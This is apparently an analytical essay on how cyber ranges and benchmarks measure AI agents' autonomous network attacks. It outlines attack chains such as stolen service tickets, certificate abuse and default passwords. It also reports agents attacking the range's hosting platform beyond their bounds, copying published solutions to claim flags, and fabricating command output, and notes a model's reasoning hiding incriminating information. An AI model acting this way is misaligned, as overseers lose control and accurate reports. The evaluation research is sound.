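The Last Ones is a much longer version of Network A in the calculation above. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this range to measure how far a model can carry an attack without human help. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network), and its designers planned one 32-step attack through it.

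### The scenario and the starting position

The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) says this involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The steps fall into nine milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the first milestone on AISI's chart is initial reconnaissance and the last is full network takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

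AISI credits the American security company SpecterOps with expertise in designing and building AISI's ranges. On its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps says its ranges have "known completion paths" and reuse attacks that worked on real clients' networks, which it calls its "greatest hits". If The Last Ones was built this way, it probably lacks most of the dead ends, as a range modeled on CISA's reports would.

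Ghanem wanted such a network designed as a whole, instead of having software combine attack techniques, so that the attack would follow a coherent story. For example, a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of the network might leak information about the layout of another part. Because designers plant such documents for the attacker to use, an agent that reads everything will find useful information more often than it would in a real company.

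The agent starts inside the network. Ghanem said that attackers have many ways to get initial access, and that his team was more interested in what an agent could do afterwards. His team also did not test whether an agent could trick employees. The Last Ones therefore leaves out the phishing stage, where CISA's red team failed.

The testing program runs a simple loop in which the model picks an action, sees the result and picks another. The model uses Kali Linux (a version of Linux that comes with attack tools) and some other hacking software. When the record of a run gets too long, the model replaces the older part with a summary. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI tells the model whether it has completed the whole task but gives it no feedback on individual steps, so the list of 32 steps affects the score but doesn't guide the model's search.

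AISI's other range from this period, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a physical process. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the attack's length as seven steps. An agent has to get through ordinary office-type computers to reach the industrial equipment.

### Results in April and May 2026

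AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completed attacks on The Last Ones, in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in the model's development.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
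|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average, no run finished | Not completed |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs finished | Not completed |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs finished | 3 of 10 runs finished |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs finished | Not completed |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a completion rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better than the first. The result on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, strengthens that evidence.

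When each step of a planned attack depends on the one before, an early obstacle can leave later skills untested. On Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers before it could show much of that ability. AISI pointed out that the failure therefore didn't show that the model was bad at such attacks.

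The token budget strongly affects measured success. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, as it did for some of its oldest models, it would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that no model could complete the range. The larger budget isn't especially expensive. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, for an attack it thinks would take an expert 20 hours.

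It is less clear whether an even larger budget would help. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to keep improving beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues examined the newer checkpoint and found that its average progress had almost stopped rising by 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of the full 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in their comparison, had also levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its abilities much earlier in the attack. The other three models were still improving. More tokens alone would therefore probably not have made the newer Mythos checkpoint's failed runs succeed.

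### What a step score measures

A step score shows how far an agent got along the planned route, which a completion rate of zero would not show. But the average step score can be misleading even when every agent follows that route.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which completed all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The three completed runs account for nearly five of the six steps between the two models' averages. In most runs, Mythos Preview probably stopped in roughly the same part of the network as Opus 4.6, rather than six steps further.

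The score also gives a quick network scan and a difficult piece of reverse engineering equal weight if the designers listed each as one step. Grouping the steps into milestones makes the result easier to interpret, but the designers still decide where each milestone begins and ends.

The more serious problem arises when an agent leaves the planned route. Suppose that after step 10 it finds a forgotten backup account that opens the database directly, and uses it to steal the data. A scorer that checks off the designers' steps might credit it with 11 of 32. Another agent that follows the plan to step 20 and gets stuck would score almost twice as high without stealing anything. The completion rate handles this case better, provided the scorer checks for the stolen data and doesn't require every intermediate step. Neither measure counts the progress of an agent that gets most of the way along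 an unplanned route before its tokens run out.

A low step score can therefore have at least three explanations: the agent could not perform the next step, it could not sustain a long plan, or it was making progress somewhere else. AISI raised the first two in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On average, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI wrote that the progress curves could not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long attack. Somebody would have to read the records of the runs to find out, and would also see whether the agent had been following a different route.

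### Why 96% per step is the wrong way to read 3 in 10

If we assume that all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, we can estimate the success rate on each step by multiplying probabilities, as for Network A. A completion rate of 30% would imply a per-step rate of 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and the newer checkpoint's 60% would imply 98.4%. A tester might use these figures to predict success on an attack of 10 or 100 steps, but the predictions would rely on the same assumptions.

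A per-step success rate from one range does not carry over to another, because a step is whatever the designers chose to list as one. The newer checkpoint completed 30% of its runs on Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, so its implied success rate there is only 84% per step. By this measure, it failed about ten times as often per step there as on the corporate network, probably because the steps on Cooling Tower are harder or larger.

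Where the runs stopped doesn't fit the assumption well either. With a constant 96.3% chance of completing each step, unfinished runs would get through about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's got through about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. If the risks were equal and independent, a model with that average would finish about 22% of its runs. It would still fail all ten about 9% of the time, so chance could explain the result. But both models' results are what we would expect if most of the early steps were easy for them and a few later ones stopped most runs.

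The steps are likely to depend on one another. An agent that cannot reverse engineer a particular program will probably fail at that point in every run, the pattern described in the previous section. Also, once an agent has an administrator's password, several of the following steps may be routine.

The steps also share a token budget, so tokens that the agent wastes on step 5 are no longer available for step 25. A failed attempt rarely ends a run on The Last Ones, because the agent can try again until it has no tokens left. The implied 96% is therefore the chance of getting past a step before the budget runs out, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

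If a few hard steps cause most of the failures, the completion rate can change suddenly when a model improves at just one of them. That may have happened between the two Mythos checkpoints, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. If it did, the rise from three completions to six would reflect progress on one or two techniques more than progress at attacking company networks in general.

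### Checkpoints taken from published solutions

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepRed, a test from Delft University of Technology that uses a similar scoring method on much smaller targets. The researchers took ten practice machines from a public website and used solutions published by human players to divide each into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. Each machine had a single solution path, and the checkpoints followed it in order. Ten models attempted each machine three times, with a limit of 60 actions per run.

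The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, ranging from 29% to 44%. The next four models completed between 20% and 22%, and the weakest completed 5%. These figures don't show what the strongest models of the time could do, because the team excluded expensive models and set a fairly low limit on actions. They also can't be compared with Opus 4.6's 16 steps out of 32, because a checkpoint on one of these machines may take much more or much less work than a step on The Last Ones.

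Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded that the agents were weakest when they had to discover something unusual and keep track of it over several steps. The models' lowest average scores were 10.1% on Fuzzz, where the agent had to guess the names of hidden directories and recover a login key, and 12.9% on Thirteen, which involved a disguised way of reading files. They did best, at 22.8% to 24.6%, on three machines where they could break in through a website in a familiar way and then gain more rights.

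The pattern is clear at the extremes but less so in between. The models averaged 14.8% on Helpdesk and 15.2% on Nexus, which both use well-known web attacks. Those scores are slightly lower than the 15.6% average on Todd, which the team counts among the unusual machines. With only ten machines, it is hard to separate unfamiliarity from other kinds of difficulty. Still, the results suggest that a planted path made of textbook techniques will make current agents look more capable than they are, while one that depends on a strange discovery may make them look worse than they would on a network with an easier way in.

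Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that a published solution may describe only one of several workable paths, in which case checkpoints based on it give too little credit to an agent that takes another. They recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each path. People reviewed 60 runs by hand and found none that needed separate lists. This is only partly reassuring, because no agent in the team's early tests gained full control of any of the ten machines, and agents that seldom get beyond the early checkpoints have little chance to show a different way of finishing.

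DeepRed also shows that a step score can depend on the grader. Reading one run could take a person up to an hour, even after some practice, so the team had one language model summarise each run and another decide which checkpoints the run had reached. The best pairing agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the humans was worse than chance whichever model did the grading. If a summary leaves out the decisive command, the grader can miss a success. This is probably more likely when the attacker takes an unplanned route, because neither model has a description of that route.

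### Missing defenders and a guaranteed route

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real networks often have. The agent also was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

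These caveats mostly concern defenders, who affect how long an attacker can keep working. The planted path is a separate issue because it guarantees that there is something to find. By contrast, nobody had arranged a route for CISA's red team, and the defenders eventually cut off most of its access.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its runs on an undefended network with a planted path. If defenders had a 10% chance of permanently removing the agent at each of nine milestones, it would survive all nine 39% of the time, and its completion rate would fall to 23%. If there were no defenders but only 60% of networks had a route, the completion rate would be 36%, even if those routes were as easy to find as the planted one. With both changes, it would be 14%. A tester who added a security team to The Last Ones could measure the first reduction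 but not the second.

The measured success rate is almost certainly too high because the network has no defenders. This matters most for agents that rely on persistence, because their noisy scans and repeated failures only use up tokens. A run that needs 30 million tokens to succeed without defenders might give a monitoring team many chances to notice it.

The effect of the planted path is harder to predict. A guaranteed route raises the completion rate, and so does the network's small size, since about 20 machines offer few distractions. But an agent that fails at one of the 32 planned steps may have no way around it. It isn't possible to tell from the published completion rates which effect is larger, because AISI has not reported results for the same network with the planted path removed or with extra routes added.

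AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and that it planned to add monitoring and real-time incident response. Those additions would make the test more realistic but leave the guaranteed route in place. A later AISI network, Zero Energy, had no planted route, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that it still had nobody responding to the attack.

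## Labs with many planted weaknesses, and the unplanned ones agents find

The Last Ones has one planned attack, but designers can also build a lab with dozens of planted weaknesses that connect in many ways, so an agent that overlooks one can use another. Such a lab is just as artificial, because the designers put every flaw there on purpose, but it behaves more like Network C in the calculation than like Network A.

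### Thirty-one weaknesses on five machines

The security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains a public practice lab called Game of Active Directory (GOAD). It has five Windows servers in three domains and two forests. The forests trust each other, so control of one can help an attacker get into the other. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) counts 31 planted weaknesses in the lab, in 14 categories.

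The weaknesses combine because one often supplies what another needs. For example, any user can request a login ticket for a service account and then try to work out the account's password from it on a separate computer. One service account in the lab has a weak password and full rights over the domain administrators' group, so guessing that password gives the attacker control of the domain. Another route starts from a user account with an unsafe login setting and continues through a database server. A third uses a badly configured certificate service that lets an ordinary user request a certificate in someone else's name. If a defender closes one of these routes, the others still work.

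Real networks can also have many weaknesses, as the CISA intrusion showed. GOAD is unusual in how many of its weaknesses give an attacker further access. CISA's red team failed to crack any service account's password, whereas dos Santos reports cracking one in GOAD in 4.2 seconds. Hardly any users in the university directory described earlier had a path to the domain administrators. One scan of a GOAD domain found only 23 users, and one of them had direct control of the administrators' group.

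People who build a practice lab want students to try each technique, so they have good reason to make every planted weakness lead somewhere. But this removes most of the difficulty of searching. If 30 of the 40 leads in the earlier calculation were live, an agent that tried ten at random would succeed about 99.9% of the time, even though it would still fail on each live lead a third of the time.

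Deng and colleagues call GOAD the closest current benchmark to a realistic company network. That is a fair description of the technology, since an attacker has to chain several techniques across several domains, but the proportion of leads that work is not realistic.

### Two sets of results on the same lab

Before building PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues ran five existing hacking systems on GOAD with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The best system, Cochise, which specialises in Active Directory, took over two of the five machines. None of the others took over more than one.

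PentestGPT v2 took over four machines with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, while the older general-purpose systems took over at most two with the same models. The team also added PentestGPT v2's components one at a time. A basic agent with GPT-5.2 took over two machines, and better tools made no difference. Adding the planning system raised the total to three, and adding a separate memory for passwords and other findings raised it to four.

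PentestGPT v2 took over the same four machines in all three trials. The one machine it failed to take over was the main domain controller of a forest. Deng and colleagues write that this machine requires a particular pair of attacks, which the agent identified but lacked the tokens to carry out. Dos Santos describes several other ways to gain control of the lab's domains, so the agent may have depended on that pair only because it had found nothing else. The result did not vary between trials despite the many routes, which is what we would expect if the same agent keeps making the same choices.

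Dos Santos tested nine newer models with NeuroSploit, a program he wrote. It gives the model 22 sets of instructions for individual Active Directory techniques and seven for longer attacks. It also checks each claimed success and moves the model on when an attack stalls. Every model started with an ordinary user's password and gained control of all three domains. The median time ranged from 118 minutes for GPT-6 Astra to 182 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and the models confirmed 96% to 100% of the 14 categories of weakness.

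Without NeuroSploit, the three Claude Opus models in the study confirmed only 21% to 54% of the categories. Dos Santos concludes that the surrounding program matters more than the model. That may well be true on this lab, but NeuroSploit's instructions cover much the same techniques that GOAD's designers set out to demonstrate. For example, they include searching for flaws in the certificate service, which the unassisted models never did. NeuroSploit would presumably help much less on a network where the only way in was a forgotten script.

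The size of the difference is also uncertain. Dos Santos evaluated his own program, and the paper is inconsistent about how many runs were done without it. The description of the experiment implies nine, but the analysis of failures refers to 27. The paper also reports 104 false findings in total and seven to nine per run, which is consistent with neither nine runs nor 27.

The results without NeuroSploit illustrate how alternative routes can help an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed only about half the categories, but one of them was copying credentials from a domain controller, which normally means the attacker already controls the domain. In a lab with only one planted path, an agent that couldn't perform half the techniques would probably have stopped early.

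This also makes scores on GOAD hard to compare. Deng and colleagues count machines, while dos Santos counts categories of weakness. An agent that used one route to take over all five machines would score full marks under the first method and poorly under the second. A company that wants a list of everything to fix would prefer the second method, but the first is closer to measuring what an intruder cares about.

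### Effort lost when most leads work

Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs of the five older systems. In 42% of them, the agent had a sensible plan but lacked a tool or used one incorrectly. The other 58% failed because of poor planning. Some agents forgot passwords they had already found, and others kept scanning without ever attacking. In 16% of the failures, the agent committed to one line of attack too early and missed an easier one. This mistake hurts an agent only where an easier route exists, so it should matter more on a lab like GOAD than on one with a single planted path.

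On GOAD, the share of planning failures was 79%, but this figure probably comes from few runs, because the team sampled its three benchmarks in proportion to their size and GOAD supplied only five of the 122 targets.

On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 explored better than the older systems with only 18% more calls to the model, and it compromised more than twice as many machines. A full attempt typically took about three hours and cost $28.50.

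Dos Santos counted 28 cases in which an unassisted model kept repeating a failing approach. In the longest, the model spent 47 turns on an attack that would have worked if it had included a required option. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistake while using NeuroSploit. NeuroSploit set the attack aside, had the model attack the other forest, and then returned to the first attack, which succeeded.

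On a real network, an agent would have this kind of trouble with live leads and would also have to deal with dead ends, so results on GOAD probably understate how much effort agents waste. They also hide a different weakness. In 42 cases, the unassisted models never tried an available technique. This reduced their coverage in dos Santos's scoring, but on a network with only one live lead it could have made the whole attack fail.

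### A compromise without a software flaw

In another test, agents got through a network mostly by logging in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared AI attackers on ranges with and without an AI defender. The company CYBER RANGES, which builds exercises for military and government clients, supplied two of the networks. One imitates a technology company and has about 20 machines in seven sections.

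With no defender, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took four hours and 11 minutes to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines they discovered. They found credentials for the outer firewall in a configuration file and went on to the inner firewall. From there they reached two security tools that still had their default passwords. One collects logs from across the network, and the other lets staff run commands on every managed machine. The agents ran commands through the second tool and eventually copied the credentials of all 22 accounts in the domain.

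Each of these steps relied on a default or reused password and on legitimate administrative tools, and none exploited a software vulnerability. An earlier session on the same network reached only six of the 13 machines, partly because the workstations crashed.

It is unclear whether the designers planted those factory passwords. The scenario description lists default credentials on the monitoring tools as part of the attack surface, along with reused passwords and an unsafe setting on the domain controller. That setting, which stores passwords in a recoverable form, was probably deliberate because someone has to switch it on. But an attack surface includes everything an attacker could use, intended or not, so the list doesn't show whether the default credentials were deliberate too.

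There are also reasons to suspect that the passwords were left over from building the range. The monitoring tools are there for defenders to watch the exercise. Both exercises have the same tools, and default accounts gave the attackers access in both. Someone who installs these tools for every exercise and thinks of them as equipment instead of targets could easily leave the factory passwords in place. Three of the paper's authors work for CYBER RANGES, so the company could presumably settle the question by checking its build records or its own worked solution.

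MHBench, another platform in the study, gives a clearer hint of an unplanned weakness. This open-source system builds test networks, including one with 30 machines and a planned attack in four phases: exploit a web server, use a stolen key to reach an employee's machine, connect from there to a management database, and continue to the other databases. On the web servers, the agent tried two known flaws to gain administrator rights, but both were already patched. It then guessed a default password, which also worked on the employees' machines. The same password gave full control of the databases in a different MHBench network with six machines. Because it worked in two unrelated scenarios, the password probably came with the standard machine image and wasn't part of either planned attack.

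The meaning of the result depends on whether the designers planted the passwords. If they did, the agents completed a planned exercise that happened to need no software exploits. If the passwords were left over, the agents exploited a real accumulated weakness that arose the same way as those in CISA's case, and the range was more realistic than its designers intended, at least in that respect. Either way, the agents showed that they could recognise a security tool as a way in.

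### Ten identical entrances and one bottleneck

The 30-machine network also shows that counting entrances can exaggerate the number of independent routes. All ten web servers have the same flaw, and each leads to an employee's machine. With no defender, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 20 of the 30 flags, including all those on the web servers and employees' machines. It captured none of the ten database flags because it never found the connection to the management database, the only planned way into that section.

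Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then put an AI defender on one web server. The defender accidentally cut off all access to the server, including its own. The attacker's total fell only from 20 flags to 18, because it lost that server and one employee's machine but could still use the other nine. On the six-machine network, which has two identical web servers, protecting one reduced the total from six flags to four.

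The extra entrances let the agent continue after losing one machine, but they could not help it get past the bottleneck, as in the earlier calculation with shared steps.

Defenders that covered every machine stopped the attacker from capturing any flags on either network. On the larger network, they did this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which no working company could do.

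### When the agent has to find the target

GOAD has many exploitable weaknesses and few dead ends. TermiBench, the benchmark in *Shell or Nothing*, has the opposite design, with one vulnerable service on each machine among up to seven harmless ones. The agent gets only the network's address range and has to gain a shell, which lets it run commands on the machine. The benchmark contains 510 machines built around 30 publicly known vulnerabilities.

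The same team measured the value of being told where to attack on a separate set of 33 CTF challenges. The original instructions often named the entry point or described the route. The team removed everything except the address range and the goal, then ran two hacking systems again, its own TermiAgent and the older VulnBot:

| System and model | Solved with hints | Solved without hints |
|---|---|---|
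| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 8 |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 | 10 |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 3 |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 | 2 |

Together, the four combinations solved 46 challenges with hints and 23 without them. The targets did not change, so half of the original successes depended on the hints. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may need less help. But Jiang and colleagues found an even larger drop when they withheld the list of targets from Kimi-K3.

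Adding harmless services had a much less consistent effect. The next table pools results from 230 TermiBench machines. A system got five attempts at each machine and passed if any succeeded.

| Services on the machine | TermiAgent, three models | VulnBot, four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 5% |
| 2 | 48% | 5% |
| 4 | 48% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 48% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 55% | 1.5% |

The table leaves out TermiAgent's results with a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, because the paper's figures for the separate groups add up to 111 successes, but its stated total is 131.

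VulnBot did worse as the number of services grew, although it had only 27 successes in total. TermiAgent did not, and with Qwen3-30B its success rate rose from 40% on machines with one service to 72% on machines with eight. Adding harmless services can't make a vulnerable one easier to find, so something else must also have changed.

The groups may have contained different mixtures of vulnerabilities, since the team chose the machines with extra services at random. Allowing five attempts also hides some of the difficulty of searching, because an agent with only a 20% chance of success per attempt would pass about two-thirds of the machines if the attempts were independent. Some of the services labelled harmless may also have been exploitable. TermiBench accepts any shell as a success, so a badly configured database that let the agent run commands would count just like the intended vulnerability.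 More services would then mean more unplanned routes. The team could check this by recording which service each shell came from.

The paper suggests that TermiAgent handles the extra services because it gives the model only the findings relevant to its current line of attack. When the team switched this feature off, Qwen3-30B lost 79 of its 118 successes. The largest loss, which the paper highlights, was nearly 20 machines in the group with eight services, where Qwen3-30B had also solved the most machines. It lost just over half of its successes in that group and nearly three-quarters elsewhere. The feature clearly helps, but these figures don't show that it helps more on machines with more services.

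### Routes that nobody planned

TermiBench's extra routes are speculative, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe several definite ones. One arose after they added a defender to the technology company's network. The defender, also running Claude Opus 4.6, changed every password in the domain but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. One of those tools, a log collector, recorded the defender's commands, including the new passwords. The attacker logged in to it with the factory password, read a domain administrator's new password and took over the domain.

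The route relied on a password that the defender had created, so no designer could have planted it. It arose in the same way that accumulated weaknesses do in real companies. The defender did slow the attacker down, as the attack took about 12 hours instead of four and reached six machines instead of 11.

In a different experiment, the attacker and defender shared a management machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions there, which contained administrators' passwords for the whole network, and used the passwords to get around the defences. When attackers could not make progress, some also targeted the platform that hosted the range, its management network and the defender's machine. The team then moved the two agents to separate machines and told the attacker which systems were out of bounds.

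Agents can also look up published solutions instead of attacking the network. On Dante, a Hack The Box network with 15 machines and 27 flags, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents submitted 19 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 as legitimate after finding that the agents had done this. A single agent running the same model also reached 14, so the team's apparent advantage disappeared.

The second exercise from CYBER RANGES represents a healthcare provider and a government agency that an intruder has already compromised. It was supposed to have 15 machines, but the attackers took over 16 because they also reached machines belonging to the fictional intruder. A score above 100% is obviously a counting error, but the same error could go unnoticed in a run that reached only ten machines. The attackers also needed about 48 hours over five sessions to reach this total, so it is not comparable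 with the success rate of single runs.

### How to count an unplanned success

The simplest principle is to judge a result by the access the agent gained, not the technique it used, as long as the route lay inside the network under test. Routes through the testers' own equipment need separate treatment because a real company's network has no equivalent of the platform running the exercise.

| How the agent reached the goal | Count it as a completed attack? | What else to do |
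|---|---|---|
| Planned route | Yes | Nothing further |
| Unplanned route inside the target network | Yes | Record the route and give credit for the access gained at each stage |
| Range platform or the testers' machines | No | Report it separately as a breach of the test's boundaries |
| Published solution | No | Keep only the progress that the agent demonstrably made itself |
| Access left behind by an earlier run | No | Restore the network and repeat the run |

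The second row requires changes to the step score, which otherwise penalises shortcuts. Designers can define milestones such as "controls an account on the database server" instead of "uses the password from the configuration file". Any route to that account then earns the same credit. An agent that approaches the goal through machines the designers never considered still gets no credit. A grader who has mapped the network as an attack graph can credit that agent by estimating how much of its route to the goal remained.

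Evaluators should report a breach of the test's boundaries, but separately from the completion rate. An agent that attacks the platform hosting its test has shown real skill, and readers who want to know whether it stays within its instructions will care more about that attack than about the flags. Counting the breach in the completion rate would mix a fault in the test with the difficulty of the target network.

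Changes left by earlier runs are easy to miss. If one model creates an administrator account and the next model finds it, the second run starts partway through the attack. Dos Santos avoided this by restoring GOAD to a clean copy between runs. Such changes are harder to spot in exercises like those from CYBER RANGES, which deliberately contain malware and other traces of an earlier intruder. An agent, or even a grader, may not be able to tell a planted back door from one the previous model left.

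Graders also need proof beyond the agent's own account that an unplanned route worked, since they have no reference solution to compare it with. In dos Santos's runs without NeuroSploit, between 28% and 47% of reported findings were false, often because the model had made up a command's output or reported a password as valid without trying it. The safest check is to restore the network and repeat the route from the beginning. If that isn't possible, the grader can look for evidence on the machines themselves, such as a login record at the right time.

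Once testers have confirmed an unplanned route, they must decide whether to close it. Closing it restores the test its designers intended, but models tested afterwards face a harder network than those tested before. Leaving it open keeps the scores comparable, at least until someone publishes the route and later models learn it. If they have the resources, testers should keep both versions and run every model on each. The difference between a model's two scores would then show how much the extra route raised its score.

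## Real systems with no planted vulnerability

Unlike the labs described above, FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, has no planned attack routes. Its targets are real products such as phones, databases and web services. Irregular adds no flaws to them and gives the agent no hint about where to look.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduced the benchmark in June 2026 and presents it as a compromise between testing models on known flaws and having them hunt for new ones in live software. Testers can repeat a test built on a known flaw, but the model may have read about that flaw in training. Hunting for new flaws avoids this problem, but the results depend on luck and on which software the testers picked, and once a flaw is public nobody can use it to test discovery again. A newly found flaw may also be unusable in an attack, because the faulty code may not run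 in the setup that people actually use or an attacker may have no way to send it input.

### Fixing everything except the route

Each challenge specifies an environment (the target system and its settings), an objective (what the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file) and a configuration (the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget). These are the same for every model, but the challenge doesn't prescribe a route to the objective because Irregular doesn't know one in advance.

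In one challenge, the agent controls an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Models surveyed the parts of the operating system that might have access to the file, picked a few candidates, and reverse-engineered their code to look for a flaw that would let the app use that access. Each candidate is a lead, as in the earlier calculation, but here even the testers don't know whether any of them has such a flaw.

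To prove success, the agent must recover a hidden value that the system reveals only when someone reaches the objective. This check works for any route, so an agent still gets credit for one that Irregular never considered.

Designers influence the difficulty even when they plant nothing. Irregular points out that installing one extra app, switching on a service or changing a setting can create or remove an attack path. Some challenges also use older software with a publicly known flaw, which the agent has to turn into a working attack. The benchmark labels these challenges separately, but the totals for September 2026 combine them with challenges that require a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when it is found.

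### Rating difficulty without an answer key

When designers know the solution, they can rate the difficulty of each part. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how the company does this for multi-step attacks. Before any model attempts a scenario, its designers list the steps in order and score each one for skills such as reconnaissance, exploit development and avoiding detection. The scale normally runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how hard the work would be for a person.

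The hardest skill largely determines the score for a step. The score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the skill scores, with a small correction for skills that score zero. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2. The overall score combines the steps in the same way, then adds at most two points for planning the whole operation. In the worked example, a ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian intelligence, scores 5.4 overall, although its hardest step scores only 3.4.

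SOLVE+ also accounts for dead ends. On its scale for the scope of reconnaissance, a task scores 0 if it gives the agent the exact target, and 8 if the agent must separate productive leads from misleading ones across many environments. Irregular admits that the scale is subjective and has a colleague review the scores, but the reviewer at least knows which steps the attack requires.

FrontierCyber has no steps to score, so it estimates difficulty from the features of the target. The estimate depends on the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how closely other researchers have examined the product and how often they have found flaws in it. It also depends on the agent's starting rights, the strength of the defences and the likely number of steps. For a phone, FrontierCyber starts with the score for the nearest comparable software, such as a browser, and multiplies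 it by factors for the entry point, the objective and the device. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

This is a bit like estimating the chance of faulty wiring from a house's age and builder. The estimate may be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house.

After the runs, experts examine the attacks that models found and judge what skills they required. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* notes that the result of a single challenge is inconclusive, because the estimated difficulty can be wrong and a run can depend on one lucky path. The expert review is mostly useful for challenges that at least one model solved, because the experts otherwise have no complete attack to examine.

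### Partial progress and frozen snapshots

Markers in the target systems can reveal partial progress in failed runs. For example, a phone's browser can't normally see which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in a model's reasoning while it is attacking through the browser, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective.

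A marker, unlike a planned step, records access that the agent gained by any route. But it misses progress that doesn't involve the marker, so experts also read the records of runs, with help from an AI grader. A model's written reasoning may also become less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls this reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

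Real products change, so each evaluation uses a dated snapshot that fixes the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. A frozen challenge can still become easier if somebody publishes the flaw or a better way to exploit it. Irregular therefore warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September, even on the same snapshot.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. In September it solved 34 of 226, or 15%. If Irregular had only added challenges and Sol had solved the same 19 as before, it would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new ones. More likely, some of the older challenges had also become easier or been replaced, though luck and changes to the agent's software could have contributed. Comparing Astra's September result with Sol's earlier one would have shown a fourfold improvement,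 instead of the two-and-a-half-fold improvement between their September results.

One of Sol's earlier successes shows how quickly the difficulty can change. The agent had to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. It found a repair that developers had added to the software's code repository 55 minutes before the run began, suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and used the repair to build an attack. It succeeded five hours after the repair appeared. The agent would have had no repair to guide it a day earlier. The next release, which came out four days later, included the fix.

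### What the difficulty bands predicted

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two OpenAI models on the same snapshot in September 2026. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). These are shares of challenges rather than flaws, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the targets contain.

Some of the flaws Astra found were serious. In the newest release of a widely used open-source database, it found a memory flaw and exploited the flaw to run its own code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

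The results by predicted difficulty were less orderly:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

If the difficulty bands worked as intended, each model's success rate would fall from Easy to Medium to Hard. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from each band to the next.

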